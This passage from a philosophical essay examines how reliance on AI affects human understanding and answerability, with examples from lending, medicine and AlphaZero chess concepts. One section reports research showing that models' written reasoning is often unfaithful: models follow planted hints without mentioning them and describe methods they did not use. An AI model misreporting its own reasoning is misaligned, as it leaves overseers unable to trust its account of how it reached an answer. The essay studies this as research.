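When a programmer has not learned Trio, its developers and many of its users still understand it, so the chain reaches a human who does, though not the one who wrote the program. Likewise, if some Polish doctors became worse at finding adenomas, doctors elsewhere could still find them. The evidence on skill therefore gives very little direct support to premise 3, the claim that some chains running through AI end in no human who understands. The support would be stronger if most newcomers everywhere learned less and older experts were no longer there to make up for it, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

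A company's private code is different, because usually only the team has ever studied it. If nobody on the team understands the program, probably nobody does, although millions of people understand the language it uses. Some abandoned programs were in this position before AI, and others must be now, given how much code companies accept with little or no human review. Premise 3 is therefore very likely true of software if it means that no one understands the matter now.

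On this evidence, people may still be able to understand such programs. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. A good engineer could probably make sense of almost any one of the changes at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the company could not spare an engineer for every change, and the backlog grows each month. A team can deal with this by studying the parts where a failure would do the most harm, provided it can tell in advance which parts those are.

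## Decisions that no person can explain

A software team that no longer understands its own program can put off explaining it until something breaks. A lender that rejects an applicant has less excuse for waiting, because the applicant wants an explanation now and may have a legal right to one.

Decisions therefore require more from the last link in a chain of reliance. A biologist who uses a predicted protein shape needs someone to vouch for the method, but a rejected loan applicant needs someone who can say why the lender refused her, listen to her objection and change the outcome if she is right. Answerability means being able and obliged to give the real reasons for a decision and to respond to challenges. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) takes two meanings of "responsible" from earlier philosophers. In the first, which is close to answerability, a responsible person should be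 able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. In the second, she is someone whom others can rightly resent, thank, blame or praise.

Legal liability is separate from both. A court can order a lender to pay compensation for a wrongful refusal even if nobody there can explain it. It is also common for a loan officer to give honest and complete reasons for a lawful refusal and owe the applicant nothing.

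### One refusal, made in three ways

Suppose a self-employed courier asks for €8,000 to replace her van, and the lender refuses.

In one version, a loan officer reads an applicant's file, talks to her, and says no because her income fell sharply last spring. She asks why that matters, and he says another bad spring could leave her unable to pay. If she shows him a contract that guarantees her work until next summer, he can change his mind. If he won't, she can go to his manager, who can ask him the same questions.

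In another, a clerk fills in a scorecard written by the lender's credit committee. The pass mark is 60 and the applicant gets 52, partly because the card takes off ten points for moving house three times in five years. The clerk can show her that line and, if she has moved only twice, correct the entry, which brings her to 62 and gets her the loan. But the clerk cannot waive the rule and may not know why moving matters. The committee may be hard for her to reach, but it can explain that borrowers who moved often were more likely to default, and it can drop the rule if moving turns out to be a poor predictor of default among couriers.

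In the last version, a model trained on past borrowers' records uses several hundred facts about her to estimate her chance of default at 7.2%. The lender refuses anyone above 6%. A manager can defend the 6% limit, and a statistician can show that about 7% of past borrowers with similar scores did default. Neither can say what in her file makes her a worse risk than the next applicant. Engineers can retrain the model, but it may contain no line about moving house that they could delete.

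| | Who can state the reason | Who can change it | Whom she can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The officer | The officer or his manager | Either of them, about the facts or the reasoning |
| Scorecard | The clerk, for the points; the committee, for the rules behind them | The committee | The clerk about the facts, the committee about the rules |
| Learned model | Nobody, beyond the score and the cut-off | Engineers can retrain the model, without knowing which reason they are changing | Staff about the facts, a manager about the cut-off, nobody about how the facts produced the score |

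If an entry in her file is wrong, staff can correct it and run the model again, much as the clerk can correct the card. But if every entry is right and she thinks the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, she does not know what to argue against, and nobody at the lender knows either. Some learned models, however, are short enough to read like a scorecard, and a lender that uses one is in much the same position as the committee.

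### Many hands

Thompson (1980) described a similar difficulty with public officials long before lenders used learned models. When many officials contribute to a decision in many different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. This is called the problem of many hands, and the scorecard already has it. The committee chose the questions, a credit agency supplied the records, the board set the pass mark and the clerk added up the points, but none of them decided to refuse the courier.

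Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks people accept such excuses too easily. If one official is excused because somebody else would have done the same, then every official is excused and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Even so, the harm an organisation does can far exceed what its members can fairly be blamed for. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers, independent and well informed, to find and correct faults in how the organisation works. He admits that this adds to the number of people involved, though the new ones have clearer duties. He also sees no reason why a court should not fine an organisation, whether or not it can be a moral agent.

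A learned model also involves more people, such as those who prepared its data, built it, tested it and sold it to the lender. That makes the old problem bigger without changing it. AI adds a new problem, because the contributions may no longer add up to a reason for the decision. With the scorecard, a patient investigator could combine the committee's minutes, the agency's records and the board's decision into a full explanation of the refusal, which no one person had before. Understanding of the decision was spread across several people, as it was among Hardwig's five.

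In one of Thompson's own cases, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people, read thousands of documents and gave a detailed account of what the American agencies had done. It chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of names would have blown the commission apart. Investigators looking into the courier's third refusal could interview everyone involved, learn what each person did and why, and still not know why her file scored 7.2%. An overseer of the kind Thompson wants could answer for the choice of model, the tests it passed and the 6% cut-off, but not for her score.

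### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias thinks that learning machines leave a gap in responsibility. With ordinary machines, the operator is responsible for what the machine does if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This rule is fair because the manual gives the operator control, and people should be responsible only for what they can control.

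Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had adjusted its own settings since it left the factory, and nobody could have predicted the delay. The delay was not a defect in the usual sense, because systems that learn by trial and error have to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible for it, and that society must either accept such gaps in responsibility or give up the machines, which he does not consider realistic.

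This requires more control than people usually need to be responsible. By Thompson's standard, it is enough that the maker should have expected delays of this kind. Matthias grants in a note that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a different point, though for a lender it is the main one. Matthias says people cannot do without learning machines because simpler ones cannot explore planets or diagnose diseases automatically, but lenders can use loan officers and scorecards. A lender that chooses a model it cannot explain can therefore fairly be blamed for the mistakes that follow. It can also stop the model from learning before using it and test it in its final form, which is impossible with a lift that never stops adjusting.

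However, a manager who takes the blame still can't explain the decision. The manager can apologise, pay compensation and promise to do better, but the courier won't know what to put right before she applies to another lender. Matthias's argument is therefore much stronger about answerability than about blame.

### What the law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a refusal of this sort on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had turned down a customer for a contract costing €10 a month, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, reports that her credit score was in fact good.

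An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or a sufficient account of why it couldn't. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, asked what the company must actually do. The Court of Justice answered as follows:

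- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.
- One suitable way may be to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.
- If the company says the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. A national law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

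The ruling requires an explanation that would let the courier understand and challenge the decision, which is close to answerability. It is less clear how a lender could meet this requirement with a model that nobody understands. Staff could rerun her file with changed figures and tell her that she would have passed if she had earned €150 more a month. That would be true and useful, but it would not tell her why the €150 made the difference or whether it should have. Nobody could describe the principles behind the decision the way the committee could describe its rule about moving house.

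No later change to these rules has become law, but the EU is negotiating one. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, would have altered Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop that change. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working note from June, lists the GDPR amendments then under discussion, and none concerns Article 22.

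According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the member states agreed their position on 21 October, and negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has a position too, probably in February 2027. Part of the member states' position could affect people like the Austrian customer. Her right to an explanation is part of the right to see one's own data, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that companies would find it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. It is not yet clear how much easier this would be. In June the Council's presidency objected to a proposal that would have let companies refuse whenever they had "reasonable grounds to believe" a request was excessive or abusive. A single question about a refused loan should not reasonably count as excessive.

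### A right to explanation

People may have a moral right to an explanation even when the law does not require one. Vredenburgh argues in *The right to explanation* that they do, because they have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. He never learns the charge against him, so he could not have avoided it and cannot defend himself against it.

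Her argument has three steps, which follow T. M. Scanlon's account of what makes something a right:

1. The interest is weighty. People cannot avoid institutions such as courts, employers and lenders, which have power over them and know things that they don't. Such institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can speak up for themselves within them.
2. Nothing else protects the interest as well as explanations do.
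3. Giving explanations does not cost too much.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that step 2 requires an explanation, not just evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the employers used personality tests, and all of them rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most people who heard that they had scored red would not know what the test was meant to measure, or that they might have grounds for complaint. They need to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

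So, in her view, people have a right to two kinds of explanation. One gives the rule behind a decision and the reasons in its favour, so that people can dispute either. The other gives the general causes of the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan, so that people know what to change. The courier's €150 is neither kind, because it only shows what would have changed the model's output, and that might differ from what would make the courier better able to repay.

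The hardest step concerns the burden of explanation, since an explanation simple enough to use may be inaccurate. Vredenburgh would let institutions explain their rules in outline and provide free expert help with using the explanations, like the help caseworkers give people claiming benefits. After Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people whose claims were rejected for "failure to cooperate" could no longer call anyone to find out which form or signature was missing.

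If a system is too complex for even an honest outline, her answer depends on the stakes. She would forbid opaque procedures for serious harms and for things people have a claim to, if the procedure leaves them unable to learn how to meet its rules. She is more lenient about other benefits. She treats credit as something people have a claim to, and notes that American law already requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for every refusal. On her view, the third version of the courier's refusal is probably unacceptable, however accurate the model is.

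Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. Checking outcomes is a good way to detect that a lender turns down too many couriers, even when nobody can read its model. But it doesn't help an individual courier show that the lender was wrong to refuse her, so it can replace only part of what an explanation does.

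### Do people give their real reasons?

Defenders of learned models can reply that humans are no better. The loan officer says he refused because of last spring's income, but perhaps he disliked the courier's accent and doesn't know it. Or suppose a committee of three votes against her, one member because of her income, one because of her debts and one because he thinks the van is overpriced, and each finds the other two reasons weak. The letter says "insufficient income", which is not a lie, but two of the three members reject that reason. If answerability requires an accurate report of what went on in people's heads, many human decisions have never been answerable.

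Vredenburgh accepts much of this. She says bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms, and the right she defends applies to both. But she denies that people usually need to know the private motives behind a decision. Australia's government used a program to detect overpaid benefits. The program assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent many false demands to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their own debts were wrong without knowing what any official had been thinking.

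This reply is stronger if a "real" reason means one that the decision depends on. When the officer gives the courier's income as his reason, he commits himself to it. If she then shows him the new contract, he must either lend her the money or give another reason, and if he keeps finding new ones, his manager will start to suspect that none of them is real. The committee is in the same position once it has sent its letter, whatever its members thought when they voted. Koskinen similarly asks that scientists' justifications be open to others, however the scientists first reached their conclusions.

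Hidden motives still matter when they are prejudices, but one refusal seldom reveals them, so regulators enforcing American discrimination law look for patterns. If an employer hires from one group at less than about four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, it may have to justify its hiring method. Regulators can look for the same patterns in a model's decisions, perhaps more easily, because they can run the model on as many files as they like.

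The objection therefore shows that answerability does not require self-knowledge, but not that an unreadable model is as good as a loan officer, because the model's output does not commit anyone to anything. Suppose the lender uses software that identifies last spring's income as the main reason for the courier's score. She brings in the contract, staff enter it, and the model still returns 6.8%. The software may then identify a different fact without anyone at the lender breaking a promise, because nobody there had made one.

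The lender may still know that her risk is about 7%, because someone can defend the tests. But refusing her is something the lender does to her, and it needs a person who can say which facts counted against her and who will reconsider if those facts change. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend for decisions like this one than for knowledge, though the person at the end of the chain has to understand only the grounds for the decision, not the whole machine.

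A lender could meet this standard and keep the model. It could promise a loan to any applicant who fixes the problems named in her letter, and let an officer approve the loan even if the model still rates her as too risky. The officer would sometimes lend to people the model had correctly marked as risky, so the policy would cost money. A lender unwilling to pay for it could go back to the scorecard, which may predict defaults less well but which a committee can explain.

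## Whether AI can be the expert, or teach people what it found

Suppose the program that gave the 68-year-old woman a blood-pressure target of 124 can also explain the target, catch mistakes in other people's reasoning about it, and work out how it would change if she were 90. Her chain of reliance then seems to end in an expert, though the expert is a machine. The program might also teach her doctor, and then a human would understand the target. Either possibility would make premise 3, the claim that some chains running through AI don't end in a human who understands, much less worrying.

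### What a machine would need in order to understand

If understanding consists of abilities, people can test whether a machine has it. In humans the relevant abilities usually come together, so a teacher who hears a pupil explain long division well can expect the pupil to be able to do it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference is unsafe for language models. They cite an experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme requires the first and third lines to rhyme. But given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", even though it also answered correctly that these words do not rhyme.

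Queloz and Beckmann therefore look at what happens inside a model. In their view, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it has internal machinery that mirrors how the subject works, and if that machinery responds correctly to the case and controls the answer. One of their examples is an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The researchers found evidence that the model was doing more than associating words that often occur together. The symptoms activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which activated representations of its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model instead suggested asking about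 loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

Other experiments have found models that use shortcuts. A small model that classified film reviews accurately relied partly on the actors' names, and swapping a name often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann think a doctor cannot avoid the question of understanding by looking at a model's test scores. She wants to know how the model has done on cases like her patient's, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is asking the model. This argument is strongest for rare and puzzling illnesses. For common high blood pressure, a good trial already shows how the model does with similar patients. And if doctors rely on a model because its internal workings are sound, someone must have inspected those workings. The chain would then end with a human who understands something about the machine,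 though perhaps not the disease. So far such inspections are modest, since the preeclampsia result concerns a single answer and the method reconstructs the model's workings only approximately.

Some scholars argue that understanding requires more than abilities. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that language models differ fundamentally from people at every one. People perceive the world, monitor their own errors and judge in the light of their values, whereas a model produces a statistically likely continuation of a text. They also say that models work with regularities in language and not with representations of the world. This last claim is empirical, and there is good evidence against it. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague recovered an accurate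 map of Manhattan from the internal states of a small model trained on taxi routes written as lists of turns. The model had a map but sometimes lost track of its position on it, which led it to make impossible turns. Whether understanding also requires perception and values is more a question of definition, which experiments on models will not settle.

Some research also suggests that AI agents handle evidence badly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas of science, such as identifying the ions in a solution. In 68% of the records they analysed, the agent collected a result but didn't use it. Only 26% showed an agent revising a belief because a result had refuted it. A good scientist would do better, but the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b,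 which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The percentages also depend on labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents ignored results most often in routine procedures (82%), where they may have had little reason to revise their beliefs.

An expert may not need to understand anything to be worth deferring to. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* contrasts two accounts of epistemic authority. The first requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements. The second requires only that it be in a much better position than the user to supply knowledge. Lange prefers the second because some AI systems already serve as authorities. But he still wants doctors to keep their own reasons. He thinks they should stop deferring if the case is outside the area in which the system has been validated, if the system makes recurring errors, if a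 comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system probably did not consider. A doctor needs to know a good deal of medicine to recognise such evidence, so Lange's artificial authority works best alongside human understanding.

### AI as a colleague

Heidari and Mohseni consider a related objection to their view that science should preserve human understanding. If AI systems can generate, explain and criticise scientific claims, perhaps they should count as members of the scientific community, and the community's understanding would then include theirs.

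Heidari and Mohseni reply that communities decide who counts as a member and who can be held responsible, and have changed both decisions before. They do not argue that machines cannot understand. At present, nobody can discipline an AI system the way a profession disciplines its members, and the system has no reputation to lose. If future systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to deny them membership. Even then, their understanding would not be the human understanding that lets a society explain and contest what it acts on.

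This is a good answer if science aims at human understanding, as Heidari and Mohseni hold. Someone who thinks science is for finding truths or curing diseases will find it less convincing. They may also ask why understanding counts as humanity's if only three specialists have it, whom most people will never meet, but not if it belongs to a program that anyone can question. The best reply is that the specialists can train others. Heidari and Mohseni say that collective understanding has to be passed on to new members, and that a machine's understanding is not passed on if people cannot acquire it from the machine. If a machine could teach people what it understands, this objection to relying on it would mostly disappear.

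### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

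AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Let z⁺ be the list for a position in the line of play that AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ the list at the same point in an inferior line that it had considered. Schut and colleagues searched for another list, v, mostly zeros, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The product v · z measures how strongly a concept is present in a position, so v stands for something that AlphaZero's preferred plan maintains or increases. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

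This produced many candidates, and they filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

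About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters at these rates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked through puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They first tried to find the best moves unaided. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved:

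| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule out these explanations, but there are few players of this standard to recruit.

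It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White profitably sacrifice the queen several moves later. Any strong player can follow that explanation and see that the sacrifice would lose without the weakness. But Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be obvious what this puzzle has in common with others based on the same concept. People can therefore understand particular moves without being able to state the general idea behind them.

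### Outside chess

Chess makes it unusually easy to teach people what a machine has found. The rules are fixed, and a program far stronger than any human can mark the answers immediately. The pupils were among the best players in the world and used to learning from puzzles. They could pick up an idea from examples even though nobody had words for it. Schut and colleagues say that other subjects may need a new language. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes the same difficulty in science, where people will need a way to express machines' discoveries in terms that human scientists can recognise and understand.

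The filter for teachability also limits what the study can show, because it discarded almost all the candidates before any human saw them. Some were probably useless, but others may have been good ideas that a weaker player could not learn from a few examples. The study is evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero found, but it doesn't show how much.

Chess gives some reason for optimism about other subjects. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be detected in the program, although it was trained without human games. Players and machines may have arrived at similar concepts because they are useful for winning. If some ways of describing nature are also more useful than others, a machine's theory of high blood pressure may resemble a physiologist's more than one might fear.

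A comparable experiment with blood-pressure targets would be harder to score. Doctors could study a hundred of the program's targets and then try to predict a hundred more. If their predictions improved, they would have learned to imitate the program, but researchers would have to follow patients for years to find out whether the doctors had learned something true about arteries.

An AI system that can talk might avoid some of these difficulties by explaining its findings. *The Industrialization of Research* suggests that people may come to need AI to explain theories as well as generate them, with no obvious way out of that dependence. Whether this would be bad depends partly on how good the explanations are.

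### Explanations that do not match the calculation

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. If asked how it did so, it describes the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. But Queloz and Beckmann report that the model combines the results of two internal pathways, one that estimates the total as near 92 and another that determines that it ends in 5. Researchers call an explanation unfaithful when, as here, it does not describe what produced the answer.

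Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts this reasoning as faithful only if the information in the question affects the answer by way of the written steps. Researchers have tested this in several ways:

- They add a misleading hint to the question. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it.
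- They change the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), this lowered accuracy by up to 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order.
- They cut the reasoning short or put errors in it. The answer often stays the same, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, which suggests that it did not depend on those steps.

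Even when some steps matter, readers find it hard to tell which. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted them 50 times from each step to see how often they reached the same answer. In one solution, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. One of these steps made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges that read the solutions picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

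These results do not show that written reasoning never affects a model's answer. A model that fails to mention a hint may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one, a possibility that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits to Zaman and Srivastava. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), answers depend more on the written steps when problems need more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. Developers may also be able to train models to give more faithful explanations, as *Position* (2026) proposes. But if written reasoning is an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer, that is a problem for sceptics too, because the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied may have used some results without writing that they had.

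How much faithfulness matters depends on what people want explained. Claude's account of its arithmetic was wrong about how Claude got the answer, but it is still a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95. Faithfulness matters much more when people need the explanation to judge an output they cannot check in any other way.

### Why a convincing mistake can be worse than silence

Suppose the program's explanation for the woman's target of 124 is that her kidneys are weak. Her doctor accepts this because it fits what she knows, but the target came from a pattern involving another drug the woman takes. A year later the woman's kidney tests improve, so the doctor confidently but wrongly raises the target to 135. If the program had given no explanation, the doctor would have known that she had no basis for changing the target herself, and would have run the program again.

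It can also stop people from looking for the true explanation. Physiologists are unlikely to study why 124 is right if they think they already know. In the wheel experiment, inherited theories seem to have narrowed students' search in much the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "Epistemia" for the wider condition in which fluent text makes people feel they know something without the work of judging it. Lange adds that AI systems do not hesitate or show self-doubt as human experts do, so users have fewer signs that something is wrong.

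A wrong explanation does less harm if people treat it as a guess. John Cade came to lithium through a mistaken theory of mania, and it was still worth testing. The doctor could have entered better kidney results into the program to see whether the target moved. If it stayed at 124, she would have known the explanation was at best incomplete. A convincing wrong explanation is worse than none mainly when nobody checks it, and people are less likely to check an explanation they find convincing.

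### Verified and understood findings

Once a finding is verified, for example by independent replication or a formal proof, people may use it before anyone understands it. But Heidari and Mohseni count it only as potential progress until members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules for managing the gap between verified and understood findings:

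1. **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. **Building understanding.** Turning a verified finding into an understood one counts as research, so funders pay for it and institutions give credit for it.
4. **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that affect people's judgements about which questions matter and what results mean for them.

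Under these rules, a paper on the blood-pressure program would state that the program passed its trial and that nobody can explain its targets. A guideline recommending the program would repeat the warning. Physiologists could get grants to study the targets, with a strong claim to priority because a mistake could cause strokes.

The rules allow AI to help with explaining. Heidari and Mohseni care about whether researchers can answer for the work without AI, for example in an oral examination. In emergencies, they would let researchers put off understanding the results, provided that the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on the delay democratically, researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for explanation later.

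Labelling is the easiest rule to follow, but perhaps also the easiest to get wrong, because researchers who have learned a convincing but false explanation from an AI system would sincerely label the finding as understood. They might even defend it fluently to examiners. An examiner should therefore also ask them to predict what would happen in a case that neither they nor the system had discussed, and someone should then test the prediction.

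### When findings arrive faster than people can learn them

Imagine a field in which AI produces 100 verified findings in the first year and twice as many each year after that. Its researchers can come to understand 100 findings a year, or 200 if AI is a good teacher. After five years, they have fallen a long way behind:

| Year | New findings | Total so far | Understood, at up to 100 a year | Understood, at up to 200 a year |
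|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 200 (67%) | 300 (100%) |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 300 (43%) | 500 (71%) |
| 4 | 800 | 1,500 | 400 (27%) | 700 (47%) |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 500 (16%) | 900 (29%) |

Researchers could come to understand any one of these findings, but at the slower rate there would still be 2,600 that nobody understands at the end of the fifth year. Premise 3 would then be true of most of the field, in the sense that no human understands the matter now.

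People would be less likely to understand all the findings behind an argument that combines several. If someone picked three of the 3,100 at random, the chance that people understood all three would be about 0.4%. Real arguments do not draw on findings at random, so it makes sense to start with the findings that many others depend on.

Suppose that 5% of each year's findings deserve priority. In the fifth year that is 80, so researchers who can manage 100 have time for all of them. This assumes that they can tell which findings matter before they understand them, and the makers of Fogbank did not know that their impurity mattered. Even if the researchers could always tell, 160 findings would deserve priority in the sixth year, and they would start to fall behind on those too. If good teaching by AI let them manage 200 a year, they would start to fall behind in the seventh year instead. To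 keep up for longer, they would have to go on learning faster every year, or the yearly number of findings would have to stop doubling.

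## Whether the change is one of kind, and what would be lost

Premise 4 says that dependence on AI differs in kind from earlier dependence on experts. A field with thousands of verified findings that nobody understands would be in a bad position, but it might only have more of a problem that doctors have had since ether. To show a difference in kind, a defender has to name a feature that meets three conditions:

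1. Every earlier case had it.
2. Some AI cases lack it.
3. Its absence matters.

The third condition excludes trivial differences. Every earlier expert had a body, for example, but nobody would doubt a blood-pressure target just because the program that set it lacks a body. The first condition is the hardest to meet, since a single exception shows that people have managed without the feature before.

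### Five candidates

In this table, an exception in the middle column counts against a candidate, and a case in the last column counts in its favour.

| Feature | Earlier cases without it | AI cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to question | Ether in 1846, old software whose authors have gone | Private code that AI wrote and nobody studied |
| Understanding that people could recover | None known, though lithium is still unexplained | None shown so far |
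| Successors who learn the skill | Fogbank | Possible, but the evidence is thin |
| Checkers independent of what they check | Cassava, which nobody checked at all | Code that AI both writes and reviews |
| Failures with separate causes | Cassava cooks who all copied one method | Models from different companies that make the same mistakes |

Whether losing the person we could question is a change in kind depends on what that person must be able to answer. If they must be able to say why the thing works, Morton's patients had nobody to ask. If they only have to answer for using it, a hospital that adopts the blood-pressure program still has someone. Koskinen asks for something in between, a person who understands an instrument well enough to take informed responsibility for it. Most scientific instruments have had such a person, but an abandoned program with no useful notes has none, even if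 someone owns it.

The change would matter most if people could never recover the understanding. Nobody has shown this of any AI result, and mathematicians' progress on the Riemann proof suggests the opposite. A lack of successors would not make the change one of kind, because Fogbank's makers also retired without passing on what they knew.

The last two candidates belong together because a checker is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as what it checks. Researchers have measured how often AI systems share mistakes.

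### Do AI systems share their mistakes?

A doctor who doubts the target of 124 could ask another company's program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think this would help less than she might hope. The study covered 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even between models with different makers and designs. When one model marked the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

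Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This greatly reduces the benefit of asking several models. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the variance in their errors:

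r + (1 − r)/3

That is about 85% when r is 0.77, but only 47% when r is 0.2. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures may be out of date. But Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much of this agreement is suspicious depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the others right. Each still scores 80%, but they now match on 76% of the questions without sharing any flaw. When Jo and colleagues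 allowed for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared.

The correction can also hide a real flaw. If every model gets a question wrong for the same bad reason, the calculation counts the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the agreement between them looked like noise, but it reappeared once they added models from other companies.

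It makes little difference to the woman with high blood pressure whether the programs share a flaw or her case is a hard one. If both get her target wrong, the second opinion has failed her either way. The explanation matters more to someone choosing a better checker, because a case that is hard for every program may be easy for a physiologist.

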